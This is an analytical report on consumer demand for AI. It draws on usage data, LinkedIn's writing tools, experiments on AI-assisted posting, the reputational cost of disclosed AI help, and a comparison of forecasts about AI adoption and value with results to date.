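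Companionship is hard to count as an existing task. Calling it one because people have always looked for company makes the argument almost impossible to refute, as with passing the time. In the ChatGPT record, relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. A wider category, which includes play and other messages that neither ask a question nor request work, accounted for 11%. The small share may understate the importance of companionship, because people who want a companion can use apps made for the purpose, and a few lonely users may depend heavily on ChatGPT while adding little to a total of billions of messages.

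Image generation is better evidence that new capabilities create demand. Requests for pictures and other media rose sharply after OpenAI added image generation to the model behind ChatGPT. Most people had not been commissioning illustrations before, so the new ability seems to have created much of this use. Similarly, media creation in the Meta AI app rose more than tenfold after Meta launched its Vibes video feed, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. But the feed also showed people examples and a button for creating media, which may explain some of the increase.

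The existing-task argument may explain some image requests, since people in messaging apps already sent each other jokes and pictures. It fits a birthday card better than a portrait of one's cat as an astronaut, which has no obvious predecessor. In the Australian records, conversations about images averaged 1.08 turns, so people rarely asked for a second version. They may have got what they wanted at once, or they may have been playing. Counting how many of them made another image the following month would help show whether the use was habitual or driven by novelty.

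## Experiments and post data on AI help with writing and replying

People who post on social networks already write, whereas few people made pictures before AI made it easy. If people adopt AI for tasks they already do, a button that improves their drafts as they write should be popular. LinkedIn, Microsoft's social network for professionals, released AI writing suggestions within a few months of ChatGPT's launch, according to Fortune (2024).

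### LinkedIn's writing button

In June 2025 LinkedIn's chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, said the company's AI tool for polishing posts was "not as popular as I thought it would be". *LinkedIn's AI Writing Tool Isn't as 'Popular' as the CEO Thought* (Shibu, 2025) reports his explanation that members fear being called out for posts that sound artificial. Being called out might only be embarrassing on X or TikTok, but on LinkedIn it could lose someone a job or a client.

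Roslansky gave no usage figure and didn't say how popular he had expected the tool to be. LinkedIn had more than a billion members, so a tool used by 1% of them in a month would have had over 10 million users and could still have disappointed him. His remark is credible, because executives seldom admit that an AI product has fallen short. His explanation is weaker evidence, because he cited no survey or test. He also said that he used suggestions from Microsoft's Copilot for emails to his boss, Satya Nadella. That use is fairly safe, because only Nadella reads the emails and he runs the company that sells Copilot.

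In July 2026 LinkedIn announced that it would remove its "enhance your post" tool as part of a campaign against "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-made content (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). Its replacement, Post Proofreader, corrects drafts instead of rewriting them. It is for paying members and marks each suggested change for the writer to accept or reject (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*).

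LinkedIn removed the old tool to try to protect readers from bad posts, so the removal doesn't show that nobody wanted it. LinkedIn's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, said the company was keeping some AI help because members "feel more confident running their posts through AI", according to Tubefilter's *40% of LinkedIn posts are AI slop* (2026).

### Four tools on a mock social network

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested several kinds of writing help in a controlled experiment. In January 2025 they recruited 680 Americans and put them in groups of five on a discussion site they had built to resemble Reddit. Each group held three ten-minute discussions, in random order, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. The researchers randomly assigned each group one of four AI tools or, as a control, none.

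| Tool | What it did | Share who used it at least once | Average uses per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Answered questions in a window beside the discussion | 94% | 8 |
| Feedback | Suggested improvements to a draft comment | 75% | 3 |
| Conversation starter | Proposed ways into the discussion, such as a question to ask | 72% | 4 |
| Suggestions | Wrote three replies to choose from: one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing | 64% | 14 |

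The ready-made replies had the fewest users, but those users selected the most AI text. The chat tool was the most popular, but people mostly used it for purposes other than writing. Only 13% of requests were for help taking part, such as composing a reply, while 35% were casual questions about the topic and 24% were for checking facts. About 15% of the comments in the groups with the chat tool directly overlapped with the AI's text.

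People who asked for feedback often ignored it when little was at stake. In the discussion of cats and dogs, they posted their original comment unchanged 42% of the time. They revised more when discussing oats or politics.

All four tools led people to write longer comments. Comments averaged about 29 words with the chat tool and 19 in the control group. The conversation starter also spread the discussion more evenly among the five members, and it was the only tool that clearly made comments more likely to get a reply.

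Readers were less pleased, and comments drew more dislikes with every tool than in the control group. Participants judged the discussion less informative and lower in quality when they had the chat tool or the conversation starter. They also rated the replies they received lower, except in the groups with ready-made replies, where ratings were slightly higher. The tools helped people say more, but no tool clearly improved the discussion for both writers and readers.

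The experiment is good evidence that many people will try writing help, but it can't show lasting demand. Participants had reasons to try the tool that someone scrolling through Instagram doesn't have: the researchers paid them, showed them a video of how to use it, and kept them in a discussion for ten minutes at a time.

There are some signs of repeated use within the half hour. In each of the three discussions, slightly more than half of the participants used the conversation starter, and 72% used it at least once overall. Those who used it therefore did so in about 2.2 of the three discussions on average (3 × 0.53 ÷ 0.72). Most of them used it in more than one discussion, but half an hour is too short for the novelty to wear off.

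When asked whether they would use such tools on real social networks, participants gave answers that averaged between 3.5 and 4 on a five-point scale. LinkedIn's experience is one reason to discount these answers. Another is that the participants were talking to strangers, so sounding artificial could not damage their careers. A better test would run for several months on people's real accounts.

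### A writing button that people used

People have used built-in writing help heavily outside the laboratory. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a draft petition. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI wrote more than half of the petitions that autumn from people with access to the tool.

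Corpus and colleagues could measure the tool's effects because Australians got it eleven weeks after Americans, Canadians and Britons. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how petitions changed in the three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same weeks. Access to the tool made the typical petition 49% longer and petitions 23% more similar to one another. Independent raters rated the writing better on average.

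But the petitions were no more successful. The share that received at least one comment within a month fell by 2.5 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The tool changed how people did an existing task, but it did not lead more people to take part.

Change.org differs from LinkedIn in ways that favour the tool. Its home page promoted AI help, most people have little practice writing petitions, and a petition is about a cause rather than its author. Someone who signs a petition against a new road probably cares less about who wrote it than someone reading a colleague's reflections on leadership.

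### AI-written posts on LinkedIn

AI-written posts are common on LinkedIn, though the site's own button may have disappointed Roslansky. Tubefilter reported that Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, classed 41% of long public LinkedIn posts from April to June 2026 as entirely AI-generated.

*AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI-written posts do better. The researchers collected 995,629 public LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors, published between June 2025 and February 2026. EditLens, a detector Pangram helped develop, scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. The researchers excluded posts of fewer than 50 words because the detector needs longer text, so the study provides little evidence about short posts and none about replies.

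#### How many posts did AI write?

EditLens put 23.2% of the posts in its highest class, "AI-generated". To check for errors, Wu and colleagues also ran it on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and it put 6.6% of those in the same class. If it makes the same mistake equally often with recent posts, and catches every post that AI really wrote, the true share *p* satisfies:

0.232 = *p* + 0.066 × (1 − *p*)

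This gives a true share of about 18%, or about 23% if the detector catches only 80% of AI-written posts. Both are well below Pangram's 41%, but Pangram used data from later months and may have used a different detector and mix of posts.

EditLens is much less reliable for light editing. It found signs of AI in 58% of posts from before ChatGPT and 85% of recent posts. The increase suggests that AI now affects many posts, but with so many false positives among the older posts, the 85% is not a reliable measure of the share written with AI help.

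Language may also affect the scores. Authors in Brazil had the highest average of any country, 0.589, but almost none of their posts were in English. The 118 Brazilian authors who had posts in English averaged 0.483 on those posts, slightly below the American average. Brazilians may use AI more when they write in Portuguese, or the detector may mistake ordinary Portuguese for AI writing.

#### Engagement and output

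Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author so that famous people with many followers would not distort the result. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's other posts had 1.5% more reactions and comments combined. The typical post had 76 of these, so the difference is about one extra reaction or comment.

Ten features of the posts accounted for 92% of this association. The most important was length, followed by the absence of links. AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links, and posts of that kind get more engagement whoever writes them. The extra engagement is partly an effect of AI if AI enables people to write longer posts, but AI may have added nothing if people use it for posts that would have been long anyway.

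Engagement is also a poor measure of whether readers liked a post. Some authors promise to send something to everyone who comments with a certain word, and AI-assisted posts were more likely to ask for comments. Software may also write some of the comments. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day. It probably misses some.

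The researchers also followed 44,936 authors over time, comparing the first and second halves of each author's posting history.

| Change in the author's average AI score | Change in engagement per post | Change in how often they posted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rose by at least 0.1 | +5.6% | +10.7% |
| Changed by less than 0.02 | +1.9% | −5.7% |
| Fell by at least 0.1 | −6.4% | +4.5% |

The engagement figures fit the idea that AI helps, but the posting figures fit it less well. Authors whose scores fell also posted more often, while those whose scores hardly changed posted less. If AI were the main cause of higher output, people who cut back on it should not have posted more. A job search, for example, might lead someone to post more often, take more care over each post and try AI. Wu and colleagues warn that their results are only correlations.

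Detection errors can bias the results in either direction. Random errors make a real difference between human and AI writing look smaller. But if the detector mistakes polished human writing for AI writing, some of the credit for good writing goes to AI.

The sample also probably under-represents posts that everyone ignored, because it included posts that people had commented on or reacted to, as well as posts they had written. Only 1.2% of the posts had no reactions or comments. If AI-written posts are more likely to be ignored, the study would overstate how much AI helps.

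### Why the button could fail while AI posts spread

The two findings about LinkedIn seem to conflict because they measure different things. Roslansky was talking about one button, while detectors are meant to flag AI writing from any source. People can write a post in ChatGPT, where writing is one of the most common requests, and paste it into LinkedIn. Companies and spammers can also post automatically with software that doesn't use the button.

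Most members of a social network rarely post, which widens the gap. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 members write a post in a given month, 15 of those 50 use AI, and 3 of those 15 use LinkedIn's button. Then 30% of the people who post use AI, but only 0.3% of all members use the button.

Roslansky's explanation therefore accounts for only part of the button's low use. Fear of sounding artificial is a reason to avoid AI altogether, but it doesn't explain why people would choose ChatGPT over LinkedIn's tool, since posts from either can sound just as artificial. Those people must have had another reason. They may have been used to ChatGPT already, or wanted to explain the background and ask for several versions. Some may have preferred to hide their use of AI from LinkedIn. LinkedIn could learn more by asking people who post AI-written text where they wrote it and why.

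Hiding AI use from readers is easier to document. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes research by Draxler and colleagues in which people felt little ownership of text AI wrote for them but still declared themselves its authors.

### The penalty for being found out

People have some reason to hide their use of AI. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with 399 participants in total. In the first, 119 people imagined receiving a message from a friend, John, about a neighbourhood event that had gone badly. In the message, John either apologised or blamed the participant. Half of the participants saw a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of the message. ChatGPT had written all the messages, so any difference between the two groups came from the label, not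 the text.

Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write such a message, each on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the two ratings into a score:

evidence of warmth = rating for a warm person ÷ (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

A score of 0.5 means the message is no evidence about John's character either way. If someone thinks a warm person would be very likely to send the apology (8) and a cold person unlikely to (2), the score is 0.8. If the label changes those ratings to 6 and 4, the score falls to 0.6, so the apology is weaker evidence that John is warm.

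The label made the apology weaker evidence of warmth, as in this invented example, and made the blame weaker evidence of coldness. In the second study, labels lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies but not for boasts and blame. So readers learned less about a person from words the person might not have chosen, rather than simply disliking anyone who used AI.

On LinkedIn, the penalty should therefore be larger for a post thanking a colleague than for one announcing a promotion. But a recruiter may care more about competence than warmth, and real posts rarely have such a clear label.

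Without labels, readers fail to spot many people who use AI and suspect some who don't. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, participants thought about 14% of the other people in the control group were using AI, although the researchers had given that group no AI tool. In the groups that had AI tools, they thought 38% to 44% were. In the chat groups, 94% of people had used AI at least once, but others suspected only 39%.

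LinkedIn has since added a "seems like AI slop" button, which more than a million people clicked in its first two weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*). The company also plans to test telling users privately when readers have flagged their posts. If Roslansky was right about the reputational risk, these messages should lead people to use less AI, or at least to disguise it more carefully.

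### What an existing task needs

LinkedIn's members already wrote posts, and the button was there while they wrote them, yet it disappointed the company. An existing task may be necessary for lasting demand, although image generation is a possible exception, but it is not sufficient. People must also expect the tool to leave them better off than their best alternative, after allowing for what it would cost them if others noticed the AI. As a rough formula:

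expected improvement in the result + effort saved > *p* × *L*

Here *p* is the added chance that others notice the AI help, and *L* is the harm to the user if they do. Every term is measured against the user's best alternative, which may be writing without help or using another AI tool. For someone who already writes posts in ChatGPT, the risk of discovery is about the same with LinkedIn's button, so the button has to produce a better post or save more effort.

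Suppose a full rewrite saves someone ten minutes but carries a 5% chance of her being called out, and she would give up five hours to avoid that. Her expected loss is 15 minutes, so the rewrite isn't worth it. Correcting her spelling saves only three minutes, but if the chance of being called out is 0.5%, the expected loss is a minute and a half, so she is better off with the spelling correction.

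Interviews with 20 users of the social networks Mastodon and Bluesky fit this pattern. Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, found that some were more comfortable with AI that corrected or shortened a post than with AI that wrote one from notes, because the post was more likely to keep their own message. One interviewee saw no need for AI even to correct grammar, since older grammar checkers did it better. Both networks attract critics of big technology companies, so these users may be unusually wary of AI.

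The formula uses the expected improvement because people may not know whether a tool helps. Someone who writes a single petition on Change.org can't tell how many signatures a version written without AI would have received. People who post every week are more likely to notice that AI isn't helping, and may then stop using it.

People may want writing help less in a messaging app than on LinkedIn. Friends know how a person normally writes, so they are more likely to notice a change, and an artificial apology to a friend may do more harm than an artificial post. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* cites research in which users of AI writing tools found them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they were close to. Meta AI should therefore get more repeated use for writing to landlords and shops than for writing to family. Meta could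 check this by comparing how often people accept its suggested wording in chats with businesses and with friends.

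## Forecasts for consumer AI compared with results

Use of LinkedIn's writing button fell short of its chief executive's expectations, but the shortfall can't be measured because he never said how many users he had expected. Other companies, research firms and panels of forecasters have made forecasts for consumer AI with specific numbers and dates. Comparing those forecasts with results helps show whether slow uptake is limited to assistants inside social apps.

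### Faster than the personal computer

The spread of earlier technologies is a rough guide to what someone might have expected when ChatGPT appeared. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly survey Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI and compare its adoption with that of the PC and the internet. They count from each technology's first mass-market product, such as ChatGPT in 2022 for AI and IBM's 1981 machine for the PC. By August 2024, AI had reached a level of use that took the internet about five years and the PC about 12, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*.

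At work, generative AI initially spread only slightly faster than PCs had. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* put use at 28% of employed Americans after two years, compared with 25% for PCs at a similar stage. The gap has since grown. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, AI had reached about 44% of workers by August 2026, in a third of the time PCs took. The tracker also puts work use that month at 40.5%, so the 44% may come from another survey round or use a different definition.

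The comparison favors AI because its users already owned the devices they needed. It also depends on the starting point. Adoption of AI assistants would look much slower if counted from 2011, when Apple put Siri on the iPhone.

Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* that the share of working-age adults who use generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. In August 2026 it was 60.8%. That one-point fall is well within sampling error if the sample was about 3,200, as in an earlier round.

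*GenAI platform growth slows as search, shopping, and at-work uses dominate*, from the research firm EMARKETER, forecasts that growth in weekly American users will drop from 33.4% in 2026 to 8.2% in 2027. The remaining non-users are disproportionately old. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 23% of Americans aged 65 and over used chatbots, compared with 66% of those under 30, although the older group's share had almost doubled since 2024.

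Much of the growth in AI use has come from outside work. In the year to August 2025, the share of working-age adults using AI outside work rose from 36.0% to 48.7%, while the share using it for work rose from 33.3% to 37.4%, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*.

Hours of AI use have grown more slowly than the comparison with PCs might suggest, and much more slowly than the number of people using it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of American work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing the August figure of 5.3% by the 40.5% of workers who use AI gives about 13% of their hours, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week.

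### Daily use and the expert panels

For private use, the nearest equivalent to hours is how often people use AI, and polls disagree about that. In February 2026, about a quarter of American adults told Pew they used chatbots daily. In polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos, only 8% used AI on at least six days a week in March, rising to 19% by August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it weekly, but only a quarter of users, or about 15% of adults, use it daily.

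The wording may explain part of the gap. Someone who uses AI every weekday might call that daily use, even though it is fewer than six days a week. Whether a forecast of "daily use" proves correct could therefore depend on the poll used to check it.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. In the panel's first three rounds, the question closest to general daily use was about companionship. The median expert expected 15% of American adults to use AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support or social interaction by 2030, up from 6% in July 2025. It is too early to judge this forecast.

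The panel's forecast for work hours is easier to check. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The experts also forecast 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, according to the prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*. A straight line between those two forecasts gives 6% for 2026, and the latest results are 6.3% and 5.3%.

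The experts were about right on the level of use but far too optimistic about its growth. The survey gave them a baseline of 2% of work hours assisted by AI in late 2024, which was too low. The economists who produced that figure later revised their estimates, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%. Reaching 6% in 2026 would have meant a threefold rise from 2%. The actual rise, from 4.1% to between 5.3% and 6.3%, was 29% to 54%.

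Some forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect a much steeper climb. The combined estimate of 12 people was that 71.4% of workers would use AI daily in their jobs in 2029 (*What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily*). Gallup found that 13% used it daily in February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). To match the forecast, the share would have to rise more than fivefold in three or four years.

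Forecasts have also been too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in AI careers and expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion. Much of this revenue comes from businesses, so it is weak evidence about consumers.

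### OpenAI's billion users

In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was aiming for a billion users within about a year. ChatGPT then had around 300 million weekly users, so its user base had to more than triple. It had 800 to 900 million in February 2026 and well over a billion by September.

OpenAI missed the target by some months if it meant weekly users, but may have met it on time if it meant monthly users. With 850 million weekly users, ChatGPT would have needed only another 150 million people who used it that month but not that week.

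Meta's target of a billion Meta AI users required growth of about 43% from the January 2025 total, and Meta met it seven months early. OpenAI's target required growth of more than 230%. Companies can set targets that are easy to meet, so a product that missed its target may still have seen stronger demand than one that met it.

Much of ChatGPT's growth has come from outside its first markets. OpenAI reports that weekly users have grown fastest in relative terms in Africa and Asia since July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that India has more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States. American surveys may therefore miss much of the growth that brought OpenAI to a billion users, just as they miss much of Meta AI's audience.

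### AI added to phones, computers and speakers

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in June 2024. It released writing tools and notification summaries first. The most ambitious feature, a version of Siri that could use personal information and act inside apps, was due over the following year, but Apple postponed it in March 2025. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of AI models, including those for Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models.

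Apple missed the assistant's delivery date, which doesn't show that people didn't want it. Low use of the early features would be weak evidence of low demand for the missing assistant, and high use would be ambiguous too, because AI summaries of notifications can appear automatically, without the phone's owner asking for them.

Microsoft's Copilot is both a standalone assistant and a button in Windows and other Microsoft products. In October 2025 Microsoft told investors that its Copilots had 150 million monthly users, and that 900 million people used AI features in its products. The 150 million included users of tools for office workers and programmers as well as users of the consumer assistant. In February 2026, 17% of American adults told Pew they used Copilot. Some of them probably meant the version their employer provides.

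This is a modest result for a company whose software runs on most of the world's PCs, but several standalone assistants had fewer users. *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (Novak, 2026) reports that in the same survey, 8% of adults used Grok, 6% used Claude and 3% used Character.ai, a chatbot service built around invented characters.

Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant built on language models, in February 2025. It cost $19.99 a month or came free with Prime membership, and a year later Amazon opened it to everyone in the United States. Amazon has said that people have two to three times as many conversations with Alexa+ as with the old Alexa. That favours the capability argument, since the speakers were already in people's homes. But early users may have been unusually keen, and people will naturally talk more to a conversational assistant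 than to one they used mostly for music and lights. Bundling also makes it hard to tell how many people would pay for Alexa+ separately.

The most widely used AI feature added to an existing product is probably Google's AI Overviews. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of American adults read them, more than use chatbots at all.

The consulting firm Deloitte expected AI built into existing services to be used more than standalone tools. It forecast that in 2026, about 29% of adults in developed countries would make a search with an AI summary every day, compared with 10% who would use any standalone AI tool. The 10% forecast now looks too low. Even the strictest American poll found near-daily AI use at 19% by August, although the polls don't separate standalone assistants from embedded ones.

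Deloitte's three-to-one ratio is also doubtful. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 57% of people recalled seeing an AI answer in a search engine in the past week, and 28% used generative AI daily. The share who see one in search daily cannot exceed 57%, so the ratio would hold only if no more than 19% used a standalone tool daily. However, the 57% may be too low, because people may overlook some AI answers.

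EMARKETER's *US GenAI Consumer Adoption Forecast H1 2026* predicts that Google's Gemini and AI Mode, a chatbot-like option in Google search, will together have more American users than ChatGPT in 2027. It also says that ChatGPT still gets heavier use.

### What people pay and what they say AI is worth

Most people use AI without paying for it, so revenue understates what it is worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the missing value by asking 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

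share who accept an offer of *p* dollars = Λ(α + β ln *p*)

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the data determine α and β. The median value, exp(−α/β), is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area from $0 to $500 under the curve that shows the share of users who refuse each offer. Someone who would want $30 refuses every offer below that, which adds $30 to the area.

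In March 2026, the mean amount respondents would accept was $124.50 a month, and the median was about $11. Most of the difference comes from the roughly 12% of respondents who refused even $500. Counting each of them at $500 adds $60 to the mean, nearly half of the total, while the half of respondents who would accept $11 or less add under $6.

Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. The economist Avinash Collis had earlier estimated the 2024 total at $97 billion, using a survey in which about 44% of users would have given up AI for a month for $1. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a further rise to $183 billion by July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, because the value per user fell slightly.

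Nobody in the study had to give up AI, so the answers are hypothetical. Of the users in this online survey, 25.5% reported having a paid subscription, far above the share of ChatGPT users who pay, which Evans puts at 10% at most. Online survey panels attract keen technology users, and some respondents may have had subscriptions through work.

The value people place on AI as a whole does not show how many would subscribe, because a subscriber pays only for what the paid version adds to the free one. That may be little for someone who asks for a recipe twice a week. It also does not show what one assistant is worth. A person might want $100 to give up every AI tool but nothing to give up Meta AI, because ChatGPT would answer the same questions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than those who used one, and suggest that the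 tools may be close substitutes.

How often people used AI was the best predictor of how much they valued it. Regular users had a median value about $37 a month higher than infrequent users, after the researchers accounted for other differences. People who used AI to seek information or get technical help also valued it more, but using it for writing made no significant difference. LinkedIn's experience with its writing button is consistent with the finding on writing, though the survey covered all kinds of writing.

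Experts expected a much higher value. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of about $450 a month for the mean value in 2026. The institute's survey method allows for larger offers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If the $500 limit were the only difference, the 12% who refused $500 would have to value AI at about $3,200 a month each to bring the mean up to $450. Some people who depend on AI for their work might value it that highly, and a few such answers can raise the mean substantially.

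### The forecasts and their results

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result so far | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, June 2024 | A more personal Siri over the following year | Postponed in March 2025 | Missed, but a test of delivery and not demand |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | A billion users within about a year | 800–900 million weekly users in February 2026 | Missed if weekly, possibly met if monthly |
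| AI Digest survey, around the start of 2025 | $16 billion in annualised revenue for three AI companies by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Far too low |
| Meta, January 2025 | More than a billion people using a personalised assistant in 2025 | A billion monthly users by May 2025 | Met by Meta's own count |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | AI assists with 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030 | 5.3% in August 2026 | Close on level, too high on growth |
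| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | 15% of US adults use AI daily for companionship by 2030 | 6% in July 2025 | Too early |
| Deloitte, for 2026 | 10% of adults use a standalone AI tool daily | 19% of Americans used some AI almost daily in August | Probably too low |
| Deloitte, for 2026 | 29% make a search with an AI summary daily | 57% recalled seeing one in the past week | Plausible, but no matching daily figure |
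| Metaculus, for 2029 | 71.4% of US workers use AI daily at work | 13% in February 2026 | Open, and needs very fast growth |
| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | Mean value to US users of $450 a month in 2026 | $124.50 in March, with offers capped at $500 | Not comparable |
| Kakao, August 2026 | More than 10 million monthly users of its AI services by the end of the year | Not reached by 5 November | Open |
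| EMARKETER, 2026 | Growth in weekly US users slows to 8.2% in 2027 | None yet | Too early |
| EMARKETER, 2026 | Google's AI tools pass ChatGPT in US users in 2027 | None yet | Too early |

### Did standalone assistants win?

Both standalone assistants and AI added to existing products have a mixed record against expectations. ChatGPT's growth, the disappointment at LinkedIn and Kakao's slow year fit the popular reading that standalone assistants did better than expected and embedded AI did worse. However, the clearest case of a missed user target is ChatGPT's, and the clearest case of a company meeting one involves an embedded assistant. More Americans also read AI Overviews, which are built into Google Search, than use chatbots.

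This comparison also depends on which products people remember. ChatGPT attracts attention because it succeeded, while few people now compare forecasts with results for Pi, Inflection's standalone assistant. Pi had millions of monthly users when Microsoft hired away two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff in March 2024. The bias is different for AI features added to existing apps, because a company can release dozens of them without a public target for any, then announce a number for whichever one does well. Failures mostly become known when an executive chooses to mention them or the company had promised the feature in advance.

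Targets can also become easier to meet after a company sets them. Meta, for example, first wanted to have the "most used" assistant, then claimed to have the one with the most users. Its later target described a "highly intelligent and personalized" assistant, but the figure of one billion that met the target counted only monthly users and did not measure intelligence or personalisation.

AI features added to existing products, such as AI Overviews and Meta AI, have done well when measured by how many people they reach. Where figures for time spent or regular use exist, as in South Korea, ChatGPT's own app is well ahead, and EMARKETER sees the same pattern in the United States. Most of the forecasts that companies have publicised are about reach, the measure that most favours products billions of people already have.
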